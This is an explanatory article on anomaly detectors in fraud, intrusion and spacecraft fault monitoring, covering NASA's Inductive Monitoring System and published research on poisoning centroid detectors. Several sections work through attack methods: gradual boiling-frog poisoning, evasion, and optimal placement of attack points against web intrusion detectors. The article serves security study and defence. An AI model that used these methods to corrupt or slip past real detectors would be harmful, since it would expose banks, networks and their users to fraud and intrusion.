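# Anomaly detection in fraud, intrusion, spam, medicine and fault monitoring, and how its training data can be attacked

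## How distance-based anomaly detectors work and how they can be attacked

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to find stolen cards, network operators to find break-ins, engineers to find failing parts in machines and spacecraft, and doctors to find abnormal scans and heart traces. Statisticians were already studying outliers in the nineteenth century. Today, a program called an anomaly detector computes a model of normal behaviour from past data and raises an alarm when something departs too far from that model. The simplest detectors measure this departure as a distance from the centre of the normal data.

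The past data usually come from people shopping, sending messages or visiting a website, so an attacker can contribute to them too. If the detector keeps learning while it is in use, the attacker can try to shift what it counts as normal before attempting the fraud or intrusion. Security researchers call this poisoning.

### Learning from normal cases alone

A classifier looks for the boundary between harmful and harmless cases, using a large set of past cases that people have labelled. An anomaly detector describes the normal cases, without needing harmful examples, and treats everything outside that description as suspect.

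The survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) gives several reasons for training a detector only on normal cases. Experts mostly label data by hand, which is expensive. Examples covering every kind of harm are harder to collect than normal cases, and new kinds of harm keep appearing for which no example exists. In air traffic safety, each harmful example would be a catastrophe, so training can't wait until hundreds have been collected. In computer security, attackers also invent new methods. An alternative there is signature detection, which compares activity with a list of known attacks, but the list needs constant updating and does little against an attack that nobody has yet described. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes anomaly detection as a promising way to catch novel attacks and the misuse of legitimate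 privileges.

Anomaly detectors find unusual events, which are not necessarily harmful, and only knowledge of the domain can show which ones are. A small fluctuation in body temperature may be a symptom, while a fluctuation of the same relative size in a share price is normal. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a customer who usually spends $100 a week on shopping but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. A weekly bill of $1,000 would be an anomaly in July but not at Christmas. Sometimes only the sequence of events is unusual, as when a computer records a buffer overflow (a common way of breaking into a program), then a remote login, then a file transfer. A detector that examines each event without its date or the events around it will miss both the July bill and the break-in.

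Many deployed fraud and spam systems therefore learn from labelled examples rather than relying on anomaly detection alone. Card companies hold labelled records, insurers can train on claims that their investigators have examined, and spam filters commonly learn from both wanted and unwanted mail. With enough labels the task becomes ordinary classification, and *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) lists boosted decision trees (large sets of small yes-or-no trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it) among the methods that do well at it. It also notes that these methods are weak when labels are scarce, when the labelled cases are a biased selection, or when the nature of the anomalies changes. Hybrid systems try to combine the advantages of both approaches by giving a classifier an anomaly score as one more input. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated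 Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) finds no general guidelines for choosing an approach to suit a given amount of data, so the choice is still largely a matter of trial and error.

Labels can also reinforce a detector's existing biases. When analysts review only the top-ranked cases, their labels concentrate on the kinds of anomaly that the ranking already favours, as *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) points out for auditing. A fraud that scores low is never reviewed or labelled, so the labels don't help the next model score it higher.

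Chandola and colleagues use "semi-supervised" to mean training on normal cases only. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) uses it in the same sense, but notes that many others call that setting "unsupervised". Other work uses "semi-supervised" to mean training with a handful of labelled anomalies. For security, it matters more whether anybody has checked that the supposedly normal data are normal. Often nobody has, and the method relies on harmful cases being too few to affect the result. Harmful or wrong data in such a training set are called contamination, whether they got there by accident or by design.

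### The basic detector and its relatives

The simplest detector needs only a centre and a radius. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) defines the centre, or centroid, as the average of the n training points, c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. The detector raises an alarm for a new point x if its distance from c exceeds the radius.

Suppose the training data consist of four normal observations, each with two measurements: (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3). Their average is (2,2), and each lies about 1.41 from it. With a threshold of 2, the detector passes a new observation at (3,2), which is at distance 1, and flags one at (5,2), which is at distance 3. The designer has to choose the threshold. At 1 the detector would flag all four of its own training points, and at 4 it would let (5,2) through. For this reason, some systems omit the threshold and report the distance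 as a score, so that an analyst can start with the highest scores and stop when time runs out.

A single centroid is not enough when normal behaviour comes in several kinds, as in an office network that is busy by day and runs backups by night. If a second group of observations is added at (9,1), (9,3), (11,1) and (11,3), the average of all eight points is (6,2), in the empty space between the groups. A single-centroid detector would treat an observation there as the most normal one possible. A detector can avoid this by first sorting the training data into clusters and then measuring the distance to the nearest cluster's centroid. The two centroids are now (2,2) and (10,2), and the detector flags (6,2) because it lies at distance 4 from both. However, Chandola and colleagues point out that if harmful cases form their own cluster, they sit close to a centroid and look normal. Some methods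 therefore also flag small or sparse clusters.

Ordinary distance also depends on the units. If one measurement is a payment in dollars and the other is the hour of the day, the payment will dominate the distance. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation against the spread of the normal data, and it also accounts for correlation. Its formula is √((x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c)), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how far the measurements vary together. Suppose a detector records patients' height and weight in standard deviations from the average, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. One patient is one standard deviation above average in both, and another is one above in height and one below in weight. Both are 1.41 from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second patient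 is more unusual because tall people are usually heavier. However, the covariance matrix is estimated from the same training data as the centre, so anyone who can add widely scattered points to that data can inflate the estimated spread and shrink the distances.

Nearest-neighbour detectors score a point by its distance to the k-th closest training point, where k is a small number chosen by the designer. With the original four observations and k = 3, the point (5,2) scores 4.12, while each normal point scores 2.83, the length of the square's diagonal. Because the method doesn't use a centre, normal regions can have any shape, but it fails where harmful cases have enough close neighbours of their own. The detector may also have to compare every new case with all the stored ones, while a clustering detector compares it with a few centroids.

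A single cut-off on neighbour distance works poorly when some normal regions are dense and others sparse. For example, suppose the members of a dense group lie 0.1 apart, the members of a sparse group lie 2 apart, and a stray point lies at distance 1 from the dense group. Scored by distance to the nearest neighbour, the stray gets 1 and every member of the sparse group gets 2, so the normal points rank as more anomalous than the stray. The local outlier factor divides the density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. This ratio is about 1 for members of either group. For the stray, with k = 1 and two measurements per point, it is about 100, because a tenfold difference in distance means a hundredfold difference in density.

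Subspace detectors and autoencoders also use distance, but they measure it from a different reference. A subspace detector finds the few directions in which normal data vary most and scores a point by its distance from the line or plane that those directions span. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns from normal data, and its reconstruction error on a new case is that case's score.

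Newer methods mostly still measure distance, but in a different space. Plain distances lose their usefulness when each case has hundreds of measurements, and *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes neural networks that first reduce the data to a few dimensions, where distance works again. In deep one-class classification, the network learns to place normal data close to a centre in that smaller space, and a later variant pushes a few labelled anomalies away from it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces such connections between the old and new methods in detail. A centre with a radius around it is therefore a fair picture of detectors much more elaborate than the one with four points, though a proof about the simple detector does not automatically apply to them.

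### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful events are rare, a detector that seems accurate can still give analysts mostly false alarms to read. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 events (0.1%) are harmful. A detector that catches 80% of them raises 800 true alarms and misses 200 cases. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 normal events. The analyst then has 10,790 alarms to read, of which about 7% are real.

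Catching more of the harmful events barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 1,000 at the same false alarm rate would raise it to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 44%.

Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusions with less favorable numbers. He assumed a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, only 66% of alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a detection rate of 70%, the 66% falls to 58%. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an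 alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The arithmetic does not depend on those studies, and it applies to any detector of rare events.

An attacker can exploit this in two ways. First, junk that sets off alarms wears down the person who reads them. Burglars used the same trick before computer networks existed, getting past alarms during working hours, when staff were used to false alarms. Second, the defender's natural response is to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but also enlarges the region in which a harmful case can pass.

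### Drift, retraining and the training window

A model of normal behaviour goes out of date because normal behaviour changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day, programs' requests to the operating system change when somebody installs new software, customers move house, and patients grow older. This non-malicious change is called drift, and a detector that ignores it will flag more and more normal cases. Operators therefore retrain the detector at intervals or, in the extreme case, after every new data point.

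Updating a centroid takes little computation. If the detector keeps every point it has accepted, Kloft and Laskov give the new centre as c′ = (1 − 1/n)c + x/n, where x is the new point and n is the number of points including x. If it keeps only a fixed number n of points, called the training window, each new point replaces an old one xᵢ and the centre becomes c′ = c + (x − xᵢ)/n. Keeping every point makes the centre harder for an attacker to move, because each new point counts for less as n grows, but it also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. A finite window lets the detector keep up with those changes, but discards earlier points that would have held the centre in place.

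Retraining lets outsiders influence a detector. Most learning methods assume that the training data and the data they later judge come from the same source and follow the same distribution. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) see the failure of this assumption as the central problem of the subject. An attacker who supplies even some of the data can deliberately break the assumption. Axelsson had already listed the risk that an intruder might teach the system to treat his activities as normal among the drawbacks of anomaly detection.

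Suppose the four-point detector keeps a window of four points, drops the oldest each time it accepts a new one, and doesn't train on points it flags. A thief wants it to accept (5,2), which is currently at distance 3, above the threshold of 2.

1. He submits (4,2). It lies exactly 2 from the centre, so the detector accepts it. It replaces (1,1), and the centre moves from (2,2) to (2.75, 2.25).
2. He submits (4.5, 2), which is now 1.77 from the centre. The detector accepts this as well. It replaces (1,3), and the centre moves to (3.625, 2).
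3. He submits (5,2). It lies 1.375 from the centre and passes.

None of the three submissions raised an alarm. This is called gradual poisoning, or a boiling-frog attack. The current model accepts each new point, but together the points move the centre towards the thief. A real window holds hundreds or thousands of points, and new honest data pull the centre back, so the number of points the thief needs depends on the length of the window and his share of the traffic. Moving the normal region towards the thief also moves it away from some honest data. An honest observation at (1,1), part of the original normal data, now lies 2.81 from the centre, and the detector would flag it. A defender who watches the false alarm rate may therefore notice the attack.

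### Poisoning, evasion and the powers of the attacker

Poisoning attacks a detector's training, while evasion leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters the harmful case until the detector accepts it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its taxonomy, which places poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment (NIST, 2025).

Stide is a detector that examines short runs of the requests a program makes to the operating system and flags runs that never occurred in normal use. In 2002 Tan and colleagues evaded it by rewriting known attacks to do the same damage through different requests. According to Barreno and colleagues, the shortest unfamiliar run in the rewritten attacks was longer than the runs stide examined. Stide therefore missed the attacks, although it was working as designed and nobody had altered its training data.

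Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by their influence, the kind of damage they do, and their specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished model. Damage separates integrity attacks, which cause misses and let harmful cases in, from availability attacks, which cause false alarms and disrupt normal business. They treat specificity as a matter of degree, ranging from attacks aimed at one particular case to attacks aimed at a whole class of cases. The first two properties give four combinations. The examples in the table follow the hypothetical ones that Barreno (2008) gave for a learning intrusion detector in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*.

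| | Causes misses (integrity) | Causes false alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on training (causative) | Send harmless traffic that resembles a coming virus, so that the retrained detector lets the virus through | Send attack traffic that resembles normal traffic while the defender is collecting data, so that the retrained detector blocks normal traffic |
| Attack on the finished model (exploratory) | Reorder or encrypt the contents of an intrusion until the detector accepts it | Send intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that the defender blocks that machine |

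The table was designed with classifiers in mind, which learn from examples of attacks as well as of normal traffic. A pure anomaly detector has no class of bad examples to corrupt, so in the top right-hand combination the attacker has to push the centre away from honest users, or get them flagged as a side effect of pulling it towards himself. The top row still applies only to systems that learn. An attacker can evade a fixed rule, as Barreno observes of non-learning systems in general, but can't corrupt it by supplying training data.

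The harm an attacker can do in training depends a good deal on his access to the data. Kloft and Laskov borrow a distinction from file systems between permission to append and permission to write. Anyone who can send a request to a website or a message to a mailbox has append permission, which lets them add new data. Write permission lets someone change or delete stored data, and getting it normally requires breaking into a server or having a job inside the organisation. The thief with the four-point detector could only append, so he had to wait for the window to drop (1,1). With write permission he could have replaced all four points at once. NIST's definition of data poisoning covers both inserting and modifying samples, so the term alone does not specify which permission the attacker is assumed to have.

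Checking the training data by hand can also limit attackers, who may be able to choose a message but not its label. NIST calls attacks that work under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Detectors that train on whatever they did not flag offer less protection, because the current model in effect assigns the labels, and the boiling-frog attack is a way to make it label the attacker's data as normal each time.

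The success of an attack also depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls. For one formal model of learning from labelled examples, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker with full control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training set can in general prevent the learner from getting its error rate down to ε. For example, an attacker who controls 4.8% of the data can prevent the learner from reaching an error rate of 5%. The theorem does not concern centroids, and Barreno and colleagues caution that many learning systems fall outside its model, but it suggests that an attacker may need far less than a majority of the data.

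Both research groups assume that the attacker knows a lot. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the algorithm and the current state of the model at every moment, reasoning that he can eavesdrop on the same application and collect nearly the same data. Barreno and colleagues say they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate him. The assumption is reasonable for traffic on a shared network but less so for a bank, because a card thief can see the payments he makes but not those of the other customers, whose spending defines what is normal.

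## NASA's spacecraft fault detector

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) compares current sensor readings with readings from past normal operation and reports how far they differ. The computer scientist David Iverson led its development at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Spacecraft faults do not adapt to the detector, so they show how well distance-based detection works when there is no attacker.

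Controllers have traditionally relied on limit checks, which raise an alarm when a single reading leaves its permitted range. But a fault can disturb the relationship between several readings while each stays within its limits, as Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues point out in *Anomaly Detection for Next-Generation Space Launch Ground Operations*. Engineers can write rules for a few such relationships, but doing so for dozens of sensors is hard. Spacecraft also send much of their telemetry (the measurements they radio to the ground) only in case somebody needs it, and nobody explicitly checks it or follows its trend, according to O'Hare (2020) in *Minimum Effort Telemetry Data Mining*.

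### How IMS builds and uses its clusters

IMS combines the readings from one moment, such as three pressures, two valve positions and two temperatures, into a list of numbers called a vector. The program first scales the readings to comparable ranges. Engineers can add computed values, such as a temperature's rate of change. Iverson, in *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, describes how the program then sorts vectors from normal operation into clusters:

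1. The first vector becomes the first cluster.
2. For each later vector, the program finds the nearest cluster.
3. If every reading lies within that cluster's range for it, nothing changes.
4. If the vector lies outside but no further away than a distance ε, which the engineer chooses, the program widens the ranges to include it.
5. If it lies further away than ε, it starts a new cluster.

A cluster is therefore a box with a lowest and highest permitted value for each parameter. In the version Iverson describes, its centroid is the midpoint of those ranges rather than the average of the points inside. A larger ε gives fewer, wider boxes, which the computer can search more quickly but which allow more deviation.

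Suppose a pump has two normal states, and its pressure and temperature are each measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Both readings lie between 20 and 30 when the pump idles, and between 70 and 80 at full power. A pressure of 75 with a temperature of 25 would pass limit checks that allow 20 to 80 for each, but IMS would give it a distance of 45 because it lies that far outside both boxes. A pressure of 33 with a temperature of 34 lies 3 and 4 units outside the idling box, so its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

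IMS also reports those separate amounts, 3 for pressure and 4 for temperature, which help engineers find the fault but can't identify it on their own. The reading of 75 and 25 is equally far from both boxes, so the abnormal value could be the pressure, if the pump is idling, or the temperature, if it is at full power.

Iverson turns the distance x into a score, 100 × (P(0) − P(x)), where P is a bell curve centred on zero. A vector inside a box scores 0. To set the curve's width, he runs normal data kept out of training through the detector, finds the standard deviation of their distances, σ₀, and makes a distance of 2σ₀ score about 20, his example of a caution threshold. About 96% of normal readings should score below that.

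### The Columbia test

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning from mission STS-107, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch and breached its heat protection. Controllers noticed nothing unusual in the telemetry until re-entry, 17 days after launch by Iverson's count. They then saw a slight rise in the temperature of a brake line in the left landing gear, about seven minutes before the shuttle broke up.

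After the accident, Iverson tested whether IMS could have detected signs of the damage in the launch telemetry. He used data from four temperature sensors in each wing, on the upper skin, the lower skin, a control-surface actuator and a landing-gear wheel. Because the weather differed between launches, he expressed the other three temperatures relative to the wheel's, which left three parameters per vector. He trained a separate model for each wing on ten earlier Columbia flights, using four readings a second from lift-off to just before the main engines cut off. The left wing's model had 1,212 clusters and the right wing's had 840.

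Both wings scored low until the foam strike. Shortly afterwards, the left wing's score rose steeply, passed the caution threshold of 20 and reached nearly three times the right wing's, which stayed well below the threshold. This comparison is the best evidence in the test. Both wings went through the same launch in the same weather, so a general effect of that day's flight is unlikely to explain the rise.

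The test is weaker evidence that IMS would have warned controllers in time. Iverson already knew which flight to examine and that the damage was in a wing. Controllers would have had to monitor many other groups of sensors, each with its own false alarms, and he reports no false alarm rate for the ten earlier flights. A high score would have shown that the left wing's temperatures were unusual, but not that the wing had a hole in it. He says the technique could run in real time, but this analysis used archived data.

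NASA later used IMS on new launches. After the accident, NASA fitted the shuttles with 132 accelerometers along the front edges of the wings, and engineers had to search the data for impacts within a day or two of each launch. NASA Spinoff's *Information Technology* lists three missions on which IMS helped them. Iverson's *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring* compares the IMS results for one of these, STS-115, with the engineers' own search. The engineers had marked 31 possible impacts, six of them critical. IMS flagged 334 events, including 26 of the 31 and all six critical ones, so only about 8% of its alarms matched something the engineers had marked. Most of the others were vibrations that shook the whole vehicle, and the developers later found a way to remove these automatically. Across the missions, IMS also detected several weaker vibrations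 that the engineers had not noticed, but none of the possible impacts had caused damage.

### The space station and the launch pad

The International Space Station uses four large gyroscopes to control its orientation without burning propellant. They should last about ten years, but *Space Station Control Moment Gyroscope Lessons Learned* records that one failed after about 1.3 years and another began to behave abnormally after about six. Controllers therefore wanted earlier warning. IMS uses a model of each gyroscope's past behaviour, trained on seven to ten months of data. Once a second, it compares 13 values from each gyroscope, including vibration, bearing temperature and electric current, with that gyroscope's model.

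Iverson tested the method on the gyroscope failure of 2002. He trained a model on a month of earlier data, and it began to detect abnormal behaviour, mainly in vibration, more than 14 hours before the failure. In a second retrospective test, he used 185 days of data from the station's cooling system to examine an incident in January 2007, when a bubble of ammonia gas formed in the liquid coolant. Controllers noticed it on the morning of 9 January. IMS showed the first signs late on 2 January, but it also produced a large spike on 6 January, when controllers had merely changed the temperature settings.

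*General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) reports that NASA certified a version of IMS for the station's cooling system in June 2009 and that it had supported controllers continuously since then. NASA also released the software to Boeing's station engineers, who had asked for it after a flight controller's demonstration. The paper describes no station fault that the installed system found before the controllers did. The software's clearest live success came in 2011, when NASA was testing a prototype crew habitat in the Arizona desert. Although IMS had little training data, within a day it detected a data network failure that the operators had missed.

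Engineers tried IMS on the launch-pad equipment that fills the shuttle's tank with liquid hydrogen. In 2009, leaks at the connection between the tank and a vent line forced NASA to call off launches of STS-119 and STS-127. Spirkovska and colleagues trained a model on one normal fuelling and ran it on the data from the STS-119 leak. The score closely followed the readings of the leak detectors. When they removed those readings and left only two pressures and two temperatures, IMS still flagged the leak, though slightly later and less strongly. They got similar results for STS-127. Engineers then tried IMS live during the first fuelling of STS-134. The hydrogen system worked normally and the scores reflected that, so the trial could not show whether IMS would catch a new leak.

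### Harmless changes and missed faults

In *Particle Filtering for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Anomalies in Rocket Engine Tests*, Banerjee, Kraemer and Solano call systems of this kind "hyper-sensitive" and incapable of forecasting how a fault will develop. They make these criticisms while explaining why their own method is needed, and they give no measurements for IMS. The second criticism is fair, because IMS produces a distance from past behaviour, not a forecast. Iverson and colleagues suggest only that other programs might use that distance to make forecasts.

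NASA's own trials support the charge that IMS is over-sensitive. In 2009 engineers used it while preparing Ares I-X, the test flight of a new rocket. Because the rocket had no history, they trained the detector on data from seven shuttle flights, using 33 measurements that the two vehicles shared. *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Performance for the Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, by Martin, Schwabacher and Matthews, describes three false alarms in the assembly building. One was traced to a test of the actuators that swivel the rocket's nozzle. Engineers had pinned the actuators to the nozzle in recent shuttle tests, but left them unpinned in the first Ares test. IMS raised the alarm because the actuators moved further than in any training reading, though the movement was harmless.

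IMS also missed faults. Martin and colleagues had few real failures to test on, so they inserted simulated ones into shuttle data. A randomly chosen reading from a failure scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 99.9% of the time in launch-pad data, but only 87% of the time in data from the assembly building, where a simulated fuel leak raised the score little more than normal variation did. To detect a stuck actuator, the researchers had to discard almost every measurement except the difference between its commanded and actual positions. Adding any other measurement made IMS miss the fault. A detector that is too sensitive to new procedures can therefore still miss a fault that affects one reading among many.

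The engineers have several remedies, most of which cost something:

- **Separate models for each operating mode.** Low oil pressure is normal for a few seconds after an aircraft engine starts but alarming in flight. For the hydrogen equipment, engineers divided fuelling into up to eight phases and built 40 models. Each needs its own training data, and the software has to know which phase it is in.
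- **Parameter weights.** An on-off switch goes from 0% to 100% of its range whenever it changes, which would swamp the other readings. Spirkovska and colleagues recommend giving it a weight of about 1/10,000. Setting weights usually takes somebody who knows the equipment.
- **Waiting for several abnormal readings in a row.** If IMS raised an alarm whenever a reading exceeded Iverson's caution threshold, the 4% of normal readings above it would cause more than two false alarms a minute at one reading per second. A filter removes isolated spikes, but it delays warnings and can hide a very brief event.
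- **A second detector built from engineering knowledge.** NASA ran IMS on Ares I-X alongside TEAMS, a commercial program that uses a hand-built model of known failures. In 21 trials with simulated failures that both detected, TEAMS was faster in 13, IMS in two, and they tied in six. Martin and colleagues still favour using both, because IMS may detect failures that nobody thought to model.

Engineers can also add a new procedure to the training data once they have checked that the procedure is harmless. But each addition enlarges the normal region, so a mistake in the check makes a later fault harder to detect.

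### Faults in the training archive

The archive protects IMS from most of the poisoning described in the previous section. NASA collects the training data from its own equipment and stores them in its own archive. Engineers choose which periods to use, remove suspect readings and train the model offline. An outsider therefore can't even append training data without falsifying the telemetry or gaining write access to the archive. The IMS papers don't discuss such an attacker, so this is an inference from how NASA handles the data. It would be less safe for an industrial plant whose control network an intruder could enter.

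Accidental contamination is more likely, and IMS is especially vulnerable to it. In a detector with a single centroid, if one of 1,000 training readings is faulty and lies 100 units from the others, it moves the average by only about 0.1. IMS instead makes a box for that reading or stretches an existing one to include it. Iverson and colleagues note that IMS treats all its training data as normal, so every training point, even an outlier, scores zero afterwards. If the same fault occurs again, it will score zero too.

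To reduce this risk, the developers sometimes clean the archive with Orca, a nearest-neighbour detector. Iverson used it to remove corrupted data and minor anomalies before training the gyroscope models. Orca works well on brief glitches but less well on lasting faults. A sensor that reads five degrees too high for a month, at one reading a second, leaves about 2.6 million faulty readings in the archive. These readings are close neighbours of one another, so Orca may not flag them. If nobody has noticed the fault either, IMS will learn it as normal. If the fault runs through the whole archive, IMS may even raise an alarm when somebody repairs the sensor. Stricter cleaning can remove rare but legitimate operations and cause false alarms when they recur.

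Retraining is another way for unnoticed faults to enter the training data. Engineers regularly update the cooling-system models as the station changes, and mission controllers have suggested that IMS could update itself from live telemetry by learning from readings close enough to past normal data. Iverson and colleagues warn that if a system moved very slowly towards failure, the updated model could then come to include its abnormal behaviour as normal. A boiling-frog attack works the same way, but a worn bearing could cause this without an attacker. The researchers suggest stopping the learning after a set time or running a fixed copy of the model alongside the updated one. A growing gap between the two models' scores would reveal the slow change, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the cause was a fault or ordinary drift.

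## How a web intrusion detector can be poisoned

Anyone can send requests to a public web server, so an attacker can add to the training data of a detector that learns from those requests. NASA's engineers could choose which telemetry IMS learned from, but nobody can check a busy website's traffic in the same way before every update. Kloft and Laskov derived formulas for how many requests an attacker would have to send before a single-centroid detector accepted a particular intrusion, and tested them on recorded web traffic.

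### Measuring the distance between web requests

Some intrusions need only one request. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a search term, and a program that doesn't check its input runs them. Hassan (2022) points out that such attacks arrive at a low rate because they exploit a flaw instead of overwhelming the network. Detectors that read only packet headers (the addressing information) miss them, and a detector that measures only traffic volume would too. To catch them, a detector has to examine the payload, the content of the message.

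Wang and Stolfo's *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* describes PAYL, an early detector of this kind. A byte has 256 possible values and usually stands for one character of text. During training, PAYL computes how often each value occurs in the payloads sent to one port on one machine, and how much that frequency varies. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new payload and this profile and compares it with a threshold. A request full of machine code would probably be far from this profile, because it contains many byte values that are rare in ordinary web requests. A patent by Stolfo and Wang also describes automatic training and incremental updating, so they intended such models to keep learning while in use.

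Single-byte counts ignore the order of the bytes. Kloft and Laskov instead count runs of three bytes, called 3-grams. The word "index" contains the 3-grams "ind", "nde" and "dex". There are 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible 3-grams, so each request becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, though nearly all of its coordinates are zero. Kloft and Laskov scale every request's vector to length 1 so that a long request doesn't lie far from the centre merely because it is long. They then use the simple detector with a centroid and a radius.

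The longer runs improve detection. The centroid detector scored 0.987 with 3-grams and 0.913 with single bytes, where 1 is a perfect detector and only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1% are counted.

Kloft and Laskov assume in their proofs that the radius never changes, because operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and because a learned radius would give the attacker something else to poison. They treat PAYL as a special case of centroid detection, but PAYL also learns how much each byte's frequency varies. An attacker who sent PAYL widely varying payloads might therefore widen the accepted region as well as move it, and the proofs don't cover that.

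### The best place for each attack point

The detector starts with n harmless training points, a centre c₀ and a radius r. As in the four-point example, it learns only from points it accepts. The attacker has append permission and knows the current centre. He has an exploit, a request that would break into the server, but it lies outside the accepted region. He wants to move the centre until the region includes the exploit.

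Kloft and Laskov measure his progress by the displacement

D = (c − c₀) · a / r,

where c is the current centre and a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the original centre to the exploit. The formula counts only movement towards the exploit, in units of the radius. If the exploit lies 0.179 radii outside the region, it is 1.179 radii from the original centre, and the attack succeeds once D reaches 0.179.

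Any point the detector accepts lies at c + b, where b is a step no longer than r. Adding that point to an average of n points moves the centre by about b/n. Only the part of b in the direction of the exploit helps the attacker, and that part is largest when b = ra, which puts the point on the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the exploit. After each update, the attacker repeats this from the new centre.

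### Keeping all the data or using a fixed window

If the detector keeps every request, the attacker's first point is number n + 1 in the data and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. His second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points to move the centre by a displacement of D. Each point he adds makes the centre harder to move, so the number needed grows exponentially with distance. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace this problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors, where Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006) first analysed it. Kloft and Laskov credit the exponential result to Nelson and Joseph and give a different proof.

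They found a much less reassuring result for a detector with a fixed window. In the version that is simplest to analyse, called average-out, the detector removes one point's worth of the current average whenever it adds a new point. The update is c′ = c + (x − c)/n, and n never grows. Each attack point then moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many the attacker has already sent, so

D = i/n.

The table applies both formulas to a detector with n = 1,000, assuming no honest requests arrive during the attack. Kloft and Laskov measured the first four distances for real exploits, and the last is hypothetical.

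| Exploit | Distance outside the region, in radii | Points needed with a fixed window | Points needed if the detector keeps all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058 | 58 | 60 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 97 | 102 |
| IIS unicode attack | 0.153 | 153 | 165 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 179 | 196 |
| Hypothetical distant exploit | 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |

Keeping all the data more than triples the attacker's work for the distant exploit but adds at most about 10% for the real ones, whose distances are so short that the logarithm is nearly a straight line. The exponential bound therefore offers little protection against the real exploits if the detector has only 1,000 points when the attack begins.

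A detector with a fixed window can also choose which stored point to drop:

- **A random point.** On average this has the same effect as average-out, so D is again expected to be i/n.
- **The oldest point.** Kloft and Laskov say that this rule behaves much like average-out, since the attacker knows in advance which point will go. It may even be slightly worse at first. The oldest points date from before the attack and lie around the original centre, so removing them helps the centre leave. By the same arithmetic, the WebDAV exploit would need about 165 points instead of 179.
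- **The point nearest to the new one.** This rule, called nearest-out, looks safer. If the attacker keeps sending similar points, each new one replaces his previous one and the centre barely moves.

To beat nearest-out, the attacker divides the accepted region into cells, each containing the locations nearest to one stored point. In each cell, he finds the location furthest ahead of the stored point in the direction of the exploit. He then uses the cell with the largest gain. If the region is about to move entirely out of a stored point's cell, he replaces that point first, because it would otherwise stay in the window permanently and hold the centre back.

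Kloft and Laskov proved that this strategy gives the largest gain at each step against nearest-out, but not that it is the best strategy in the long run. They simulated it with 100 artificial training points, 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. With few dimensions, the attack moved it about as far as it would against a detector that keeps everything, but with many dimensions nearest-out was even easier to attack than average-out. More dimensions leave more empty space around each stored point, which gives the attacker more room to place a useful point.

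### When honest visitors send requests too

Honest requests pull the centre back towards where it started. Suppose the attacker sends a fraction ν of all requests to an average-out detector. Each of his points moves the centre forward by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it moves the current centre back by D/n. The expected change per request is

ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n.

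At first D is small and the attacker gains. As D grows, so does the pull of the honest requests, and the two balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement never exceeds that value. The full formula is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] × ν/(1 − ν),

where i now counts all requests, honest and hostile.

The cap, in radii, is the ratio of hostile to honest requests. An attacker with 5% of the traffic sends 5 hostile requests for every 95 honest ones, so he can expect to move the centre by at most 5/95, or 0.053 radii. That isn't enough for any exploit in the table. To reach the WebDAV exploit, he needs 0.179 hostile requests for each honest one, or 15.2% of the traffic.

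An attacker who sends just over this critical share of the traffic makes slow progress. With a 16% share and n = 1,000, the formula gives about 3,340 requests before the WebDAV exploit passes, about 535 of them from the attacker. With a 20% share, the total falls to about 1,570, with about 315 from the attacker.

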